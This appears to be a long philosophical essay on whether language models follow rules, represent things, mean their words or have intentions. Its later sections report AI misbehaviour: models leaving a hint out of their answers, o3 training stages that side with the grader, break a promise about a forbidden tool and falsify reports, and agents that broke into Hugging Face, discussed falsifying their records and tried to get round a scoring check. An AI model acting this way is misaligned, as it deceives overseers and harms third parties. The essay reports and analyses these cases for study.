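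Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that the model inferred the theorem. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a random number generator that happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence accords with the rule "add 2", but the generator is not following that rule. A random generator could, in principle, also print a valid proof. Luck does not explain hundreds of new results, so something in OpenAI's model must account for them. But Lean checks only the finished text, and would accept the proof whether or not the model had taken the earlier lines to support the later ones, as Boghossian requires for inference. Lean itself applies logical rules without error, yet few people would say that it believes the theorems it accepts.

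Tanswell and Berg are more interested in whether such proofs can give mathematicians the kind of justification they expect from a proof. They think such proofs cannot, however reliable the models become. A model learns from a finite number of examples, so it may have acquired a concept that differs from ours in a case nobody has tried. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. The example resembles Kripke's quus, but they are not sceptical about human mathematicians, who have similar brains and upbringings and rarely diverge in this way. Models have already made mistakes in strange places. Tanswell and Berg compare trusting them to relying on the Miller–Rabin test, which can show with as high a probability as we like that a number is prime, but cannot prove it.

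Tanswell and Berg think that checking by hand does not fully solve the problem. Mathematicians know where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, but a model may make one in a routine passage that any competent author would get right, and its prose will still sound confident. As models improve and mistakes become rarer, it also gets harder to stay alert for them. Tanswell and Berg do not think that programs like Lean solve the problem either. If a model has to translate an ordinary proof into Lean's language, it may produce a valid proof of some trivial statement instead of the intended theorem.

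This last objection is much weaker if mathematicians write or check the Lean version of the theorem themselves and the model supplies only the proof. If the model then writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1389, Lean will reject the line. People need to read only the theorem and the definitions and assumptions it relies on, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Papers without code must still be checked by hand, which is difficult.

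Tanswell and Berg also have some sympathy for the view that a proof is a report of an activity, in which someone forms a plan to establish a theorem and carries it out. On this view, when a model writes "We need to show", there is no plan behind the words. Tanswell and Berg worry that this objection might exclude AI by definition, and they expect many mathematicians to use a correct proof without caring about the model's intentions. One could also test for a plan by altering a model's written outline and seeing whether the proof changes. Tanswell and Berg are also concerned about understanding, and this concern is harder to answer because Lean can certify a theorem without anyone understanding why it is true. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1977, when a computer checked the huge number of cases in the proof of the four colour theorem.

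### People who give the wrong reasons

People also misstate the reasons for what they do. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres had been surgically separated, invented explanations for what their left hands did, and healthy people can make similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded from a review of experiments that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. In one of the studies, summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged the quality of several items of clothing. They strongly favoured the item on the far right, although the researchers varied the order. No one mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

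According to a passage quoted in *The limits of introspection*, Nisbett and Wilson thought people base such explanations on their own theories of cause and effect. A shopper knows that people often choose clothes for their quality, so she says she did too. Claude's mistaken claim to have carried the 1 may similarly come from the explanations of sums that people have written.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who treat the clothing study as evidence against introspection misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. One could argue, for example, that a shopper knows she liked the feel of the fabric, and is ignorant only of why that item felt nicer to her than the others. On either reading, people can be wrong about the causes of their choices and still follow rules, so an unfaithful chain of thought is not enough to show that a model does not follow rules.

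However, many of Young's models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers to the user. A keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The shoppers, by contrast, did not think about the position of the clothes and then leave it out of their explanations. A person who did that would be withholding a reason, but these figures do not show that a model withholds anything in this sense.

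A shopper is accountable for the reason she gives, even if it isn't what caused her choice. If she says she chose a pair of stockings because it was the softest, and a friend finds a softer pair, she should change either her choice or her explanation.

### Commitments and entitlements

The American philosopher Robert Brandom made this sort of answerability central to his account of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his view, anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, illustrates this with Brandom's example. Someone who says that a raspberry is red is normally committed to its being ripe, whereas a red blackberry is unripe. Others can ask what entitles her to her claim, and if it conflicts with something else she has said, she has to give up one of the two. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements,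 which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that language models conform to rules without following them. Brandom rejects "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, because it leaves no difference between being bound by a rule and happening to fit it. Sambrotta thinks models achieve only this sort of regularity, even when developers train them with human feedback. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a commitment she must answer for, whereas a model merely learns which words are likely to follow others. A model can offer reasons and retract claims when asked, but according to Sambrotta it only simulates assertion.

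Part of this argument is too quick, because how a system learned does not establish what it learned. The network that adds modulo 113 learned from examples by statistical training, but the procedure it learned also works for sums that were not in those examples. When parents correct a child, her brain presumably also changes in small ways. Sambrotta would need evidence from inside the models to show that they respond only to patterns of words. The point about answerability does not depend on such evidence, because it concerns how other people treat the speaker.

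Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in a conversation between a person and a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the results, and the model's words count for something only if people take them up. He thinks this will remain true however capable models become. Drawing on Wittgenstein and Kripke, he argues that no fact about an isolated system can establish that it follows rules, because following rules requires a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. He concludes that no evidence about a system's behavior can show that it meets this requirement.

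OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts fit this description, since the company withdrew them and any damage was to its reputation. But Kripke's argument also applies to isolated people, so it does not determine which members of a practice count as participants. Users constantly challenge what a language model writes, so a model in use is not isolated. Fenoglio seems to think these challenges do not give the model the right position because it bears no consequences. By that standard, a toddler is not yet a participant, since her parents answer for her. She will gradually become one, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

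### Training by correction

Brandom's theory can also support a more favourable view of language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that the theory suits these models because it explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inferences, not by a prior connection between words and the world. The theory also does not start from intentions or other mental states, so we can use it to interpret what a model writes without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

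Arai and Tsugawa find a place for norms in training with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a separate network learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer. Its error for each pair is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−d)),

where *d* is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the error is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the error is about 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards people's preferences. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly without departing too far from how it wrote before.

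Training a language model resembles the way Sellars's trainers teach a child to talk. People's views about what makes a good answer help to explain what a trained model writes, just as the trainers' rule helps to explain what the child says before she understands the rule. In a related proposal, Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to children at an early stage of learning to talk, and credit chatbots with "proto-assertion". Sambrotta rejects this proposal because it assumes that models are partly sensitive to norms of inference.

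The comparison with Sellars's child is reasonable but limited, because a preference between two answers does not include the reason for it. If people tend to prefer confident answers, a model may learn to sound confident rather than to be accurate. A child can ask her parents why they corrected her. Anthropic's constitution brings a model's training closer to the child's by giving reasons along with the rules, though the model may learn to repeat the reasons without using them. Even when she is given reasons, Sellars's child does not follow rules in the full sense until she can criticise and train herself.

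### What taking part would require

The linguist David Schlangen described a similar step before ChatGPT existed. His paper *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it, which means treating it as a possible reason that one can offer, request or dispute. Suppose you say "There is a tiger" and I think the animal is a leopard. I can tell you that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and you can accept this or argue with me. Children encounter such exchanges early. In a 1986 study that Schlangen cites, about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to a correction or clarification. People can also dispute the norm itself, as when the US Supreme Court decided in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although they are botanically fruits.

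Schlangen thought that the language systems of 2022 could only conform, because developers trained them to be accurate rather than to take part in such exchanges. Today's models can explain the difference between a tiger and a leopard, ask what a user means and argue about tomatoes, so they have acquired much of the ability that Schlangen found missing. But he also expected speakers to face consequences when their commitments turn out to be unwarranted, and he held that organisations must take on the commitments of the systems they deploy.

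Researchers can test whether a model that gives up a claim also gives up the conclusions that depended on it. In November 2025 Muhammad ran a small version of this test, asking Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation instead, partly because such companions could provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found the companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claim and that severe harm would make a ban easier to defend, but it did not describe that claim as false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how to revise a view but did not fully revise its own.

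One conversation is very little evidence, and some caution seems reasonable when the user has made up the findings. Muhammad also accepts that people often forget what they have said or don't make clear that they have changed their minds. A better test would present the model with real evidence against many different claims and check whether conclusions that relied on those claims reappeared in its later answers.

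Anyone running such a test would have to decide whose commitments to track. Conversations do not usually change a model's weights, so a model that withdraws a claim in one conversation may make it again in the next. We would think a person who did this was dishonest or very forgetful. But we could treat each conversation as a separate speaker, or treat the model and its stored notes on earlier conversations as a single speaker. The choice matters to Brandom's scorekeepers because two incompatible claims are a problem only if the same speaker made both.

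Researchers could also test whether a model can dispute a rule. They could give it a bad rule with a plausible justification, see whether it objects, and then see whether it objects to other rules with the same flaw. Anthropic hopes that Claude could construct the rules for itself. To test this, the company could leave one rule and its reasons out of the training and see whether the model arrives at the rule from everything else it has learned.

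Experiments on a model cannot establish that it is answerable for what it says, because that depends partly on how people respond to it. People can stop relying on a model that makes false claims, and its developer can retrain it. Retraining changes what the model will say, much as criticism can change what a person says. But it is hard to see how retraining could be a sanction unless the model had something at stake.

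## Whether machine learning systems represent or intend, 2020 to 2026

We have to decide what "the model" is before we can ask whether it means or wants anything, or has anything at stake. One option is to treat each conversation as a separate speaker, as a scorekeeper in Brandom's sense might.

### Candidates for the subject

The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. They seem to be what Kenny called the vehicle of an ability rather than its possessor, as brakes are the vehicle of a car's ability to stop. Denying that the weights believe anything therefore leaves open whether something else does.

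A running copy of a model that handles one conversation is a better candidate for representing or intending, because it at least responds to what people tell it. Philosophers call it a virtual instance because its calculations need not stay on one computer. Bennett and Hacker could not object that it is only part of a larger whole, and would have to rely on their claim that machines understand nothing.

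A third candidate is the character that the model presents, which may be a patient tutor in one reply and a pirate in the next. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommended caution about such characters in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A chatbot may agree to think of an object and let a user guess it in twenty questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but rerunning the last step may produce a different object that fits them equally well. The character claimed to have an object in mind but had none in particular. A newer model that writes a hidden chain of thought could choose an object first. If ascribing a thought to a character is a mistake, it is the mistake of taking fiction for fact rather than one about parts and wholes, since Hamlet is not a part of the actor who plays him.

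*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that these characters are more than passing fictions. It cites evidence that a model's stable characters correspond to distinct regions in the space of its possible activity patterns, and that a region, once active, tends to stay active as the conversation continues. It then proposes two further candidates for what a mind is. A mind might be the part of a conversation during which one such region is active, in which case a change of character would replace one mind with another. Or it might be the set of mechanisms in the model that contribute to behaviour whenever that region is active. The second proposal is directly open to Bennett and Hacker's objection, since these mechanisms are parts of the model.

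Developers combine a language model with stored notes, instructions and programs that the model can operate, and call the result an agent. Because the model is only one component, saying that it wants to finish a task would be like saying that a clock's mainspring keeps time, and a critic could insist that only the whole agent could want this. But it is hard to say where an agent ends, for example when two agents write to the same file of notes.

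What counts as evidence depends on what is said to have the belief. Inconsistent answers in different conversations are evidence against the model as a whole having a settled belief, but they are little evidence either way about whether one running copy has a belief that lasts as long as its conversation.

### What representation requires

A state inside any of these candidates might correlate with something in the world without representing it. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, most theories require that the state carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information. Theories must also explain how the state could be wrong. If a frog's brain responds in the same way to flies and to the occasional bee, we need some reason to say that the frog mistakes the bee for a fly rather than correctly detecting "fly or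 bee".

Researchers can test whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, and whether it uses that information. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model makes "are" more probable than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers first train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the model's activity whether a subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds with new sentences, the activity carries the information. They then erase this information and leave the rest of the activity intact. In a 2022 study by Karim Lasri and colleagues, this made the model worse at choosing the right verb, so the model had been using the information.

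A further test uses the model's errors. Suppose the model writes "are" after a singular subject, and the probe classifies its activity as plural. If researchers shift the activity to singular and the model now writes "is", a wrong inner state probably caused the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner add that this test presupposes that the state has the function of tracking the subject's number. They look for that function in training, which kept the state because it helped to predict the next word. Millikan answered Kripke in the same way, but appealed to evolution rather than learning.

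Such a function concerns only words, and it is harder to explain how a model could represent Paris and not just the word "Paris". A network called Othello-GPT shows that training on text alone can produce something like a map. Researchers trained it only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from its activity, and when they changed that activity to flip a piece, the network chose moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that it tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules, much as some language models do arithmetic.

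Othello, however, is a small, orderly domain. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that training a model to predict the next word does not give its states the function of representing things outside language. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that developers later train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and people prefer true answers. This training may preserve states that help a model produce true statements about Paris, in which case the model could represent Paris without a camera or a body. But people reward answers they *think* are true, so a state might persist because it tracks what the judges will accept rather than what is true. Only an experiment that separates the two could show which it tracks.

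According to Millière and Buckner, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein concluded in 2024 that there are strong reasons to think language models have inner states that meet the main conditions for representation. They were less sure that these states are beliefs, because a model's answers often change with the wording of the question. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes that worked on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Presumably they had learned to recognise something that correlates with truth, such as being a plain positive sentence of the kind found in an encyclopedia. Those probes therefore did not detect beliefs, but the models may still have them.

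### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

To support the first claim, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes something stuck in a window for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, although it is true if "bat" means the sports equipment. Her intention must therefore have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, since any sound or mark could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker with one of them.

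They do not require Sita to think about conventions. Her intention can be implicit, meaning she has a separate concept for each kind of bat and one of these concepts explains why she spoke. Here they draw on Evans and Davies, whose account of tacit knowledge also relied on inner states with the right causes and effects.

Their main argument that models lack such states is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind is meant, but this is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that each word or part of a word starts with a general-purpose list of numbers, which the model then adjusts, layer by layer, to fit the surrounding text. "Bat" should therefore end up with different encodings in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. If researchers replaced the cave encoding with the cricket encoding and the model began to write about cricket,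 the encoding would explain the model's words in roughly the way that Sita's concept explains hers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second argument does not depend on this detail. The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, nothing in it marks its numbers as encoding words, and those numbers could also be interpreted in endless ways. But so could the firing of neurons, and Kripke's sceptic would say the same about whatever Sita has in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cannot answer simply that Sita has seen bats, because they agree that someone who learned the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page can still talk about Peano.

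The example of Peano suggests another way a model's words could have meaning. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that we should ask what gives words, rather than thoughts, their meaning. He applies Evans's account of names, in which some people know the bearer of a name and others rely on those people when they use it. A model might belong to the second group, and its words would then mean what they mean in the shared language even if it had no thoughts.

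Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that relying on other people's use of a word also requires an intention. Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has not used it to refer to the emperor. This shows that an intention can break the link with earlier uses. It is less clear that maintaining the link requires an intention when nobody is trying to break it, and a model normally continues the patterns of use in its training text.

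The disagreement has practical consequences. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, Grindrod can say that its statement was false, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye must say that it made no statement. On their view, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words, as we might with an English sentence traced by an ant, and this pretence gives the words an "ersatz meaning". The pretence is often useful, but in this case it has misled the patient.

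Neither side needs to suppose that the model believes anything about the dose, but Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do suppose this. In 2021 they argued that a system can refer to the main causal source of its information without having beliefs or other attitudes. By 2025, according to Millière and Buckner, they were arguing that such systems have beliefs and intentions in the full sense. They take it at face value when we say that a chatbot answered our question. Since answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, they argue, we are entitled to ascribe those too, without first looking inside the model.

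If answering questions in the full sense requires beliefs, anyone who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs can equally conclude that it doesn't answer questions in that sense. Similarly, we may say that a satellite navigation system "thinks" we are in a field, but it does not think. In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish makes the more limited suggestion that language models play a game in which the moves are contributions to a conversation. A chess program's moves give us reason to say that it is trying to win, but not that it hates bishops. In the same way, when a chatbot writes that it is sorry about your dog, we may have reason to say only that it is trying to make an appropriate reply. But a model could also be trying to help the user, or to get high scores for its replies, and in most conversations these aims would lead to the same words.

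### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that aims to do what its users want from one that aims to do what it believes its grader rewards. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The two aims produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want, just as two grammars can agree on every sentence in the training data but differ on others.

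The researchers, from the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI, created disagreements. They took a model and trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, graders prefer single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The choice makes no difference to what the code does. The documents described only what each party prefers, and never how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. If *R* is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, then

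gap = *R*(grader prefers single, users double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users single).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences have to conflict because, when the researchers changed only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others shared it. A model that cared only about users might then have changed its style to please them.

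They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that did not include the safety training a released model receives. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When two of those others conflicted with each other, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed much less. The training had therefore not just made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

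In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completed tasks and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they described the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify a report produced a similar pattern.

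This is good evidence that information about the grader came to guide the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The main results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents also changes the model, so the researchers drew their conclusion about the original from the behaviour of altered copies, and they did not check broadly for other effects of the training.

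They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The definition assumes that models have beliefs but doesn't require them to want reward. A model counts as a reward-seeker whether it pleases graders as an end in itself or to avoid being retrained.

### A motive for a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

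Its most direct evidence is the agents' written reasoning. METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so most showed both. The model classified the scoring program as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check this sorting carefully and considered the two motives hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

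Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with planted hints showed. There is some reason to trust it more than usual in this case. OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so training put less pressure on the agents to make theirs look good. The agents discussed at length how to falsify the records of their actions, but showed few signs of trying to disguise their reasoning.

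The agents' behaviour supports METR's explanation better than the percentages do. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the data without exploiting the weakness. An agent that only wanted the data would have submitted it then. These agents held back because they believed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the data in the wrong way, and they spent days looking for a way round this check.

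As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, and the agents could have passed with the answer they already had. No fact about the real scorer explains why they kept going. We can explain it only by mentioning how they took the scorer to work, and they were wrong about that. This is the kind of error that theories of representation require, and it occurred in a system whose designers did not intend it to represent the scorer.

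METR could not run the best test of its explanation because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95% of the agents. In that test, researchers would have told some agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If those agents had submitted an answer and stopped, while agents that weren't told kept looking for the scoring program, METR's account of the motive would be much better supported.

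### Three readings of the two cases

A realist about the mind holds that an intention is an inner state, which a system either has or lacks regardless of how useful it is to talk as if it had one. She would give more weight to the experiment on promises than to METR's report, because the researchers changed what a model had learned about the grader and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. But she would still want to find the inner state. Højmark and colleagues mention evidence of this kind from Anthropic, whose researchers suppressed a pattern associated with graders inside Claude Fable 5. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward in training. A realist could conclude that the model represents graders and uses the representation. She might also ask whether the same state leads the model to choose new means when the old ones fail before she called it an intention. The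 agents at Hugging Face changed their methods repeatedly, but nobody has identified a state inside them that explains those changes.

For an interpretationist, to have an intention is just to be a system whose behaviour is best explained by ascribing one. Dennett's intentional stance reflects this view. In the promise experiment, the description "It does what it thinks the grader rewards" predicts the late version's behaviour well and the early version's poorly, so on this view the late version has the intention to a greater degree. An interpretationist can also accept METR's account without evidence from inside the agents, because ascribing a false belief about the scorer explains days of otherwise pointless work. The agents that seemed to want both the scoring program and the solutions would trouble her less than they would a realist. If both descriptions explain everything an agent did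 equally well, there may be no further fact about which motive was primary.

A follower of Hacker would first object to the word "promise". He would say that making a promise takes more than producing the words "I promise", and that a machine cannot break a promise if it does not understand what a promise commits it to. He could accept every number in the experiment and say that the documents changed what the model was disposed to do. But to predict the *direction* of the change, he has to mention the documents' claims about the grader. Rescorla made a similar point about the visual system.

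A follower of Hacker would find the agents at Hugging Face harder to dismiss. Like Bennett and Hacker's child looking for the cat under the sofa, they searched for the scoring program where they thought it might be, asked one another for help and tried elsewhere when they failed. Some wrote that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do, and nearly all of these took part anyway, so they could state a rule while breaking it. Hacker's follower can reply that a child's search is part of a life in which she also gets hungry, hurts herself and misses the cat, and that without such a background the same movements do not amount to wanting anything. He would then need to say how much of that background is necessary, since a person can want to know how a test is scored without being hungry or hurt.

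He might do better to ask who the subject was. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and wrote that the results would help their "peers". METR describes this as altruism. If each running agent is a subject, the description fits, because one gave up its chance for the sake of others. But almost all of them ran on the same weights. If the subject is the model as a whole, it gave up one attempt out of hundreds to improve the rest, which isn't altruistic.
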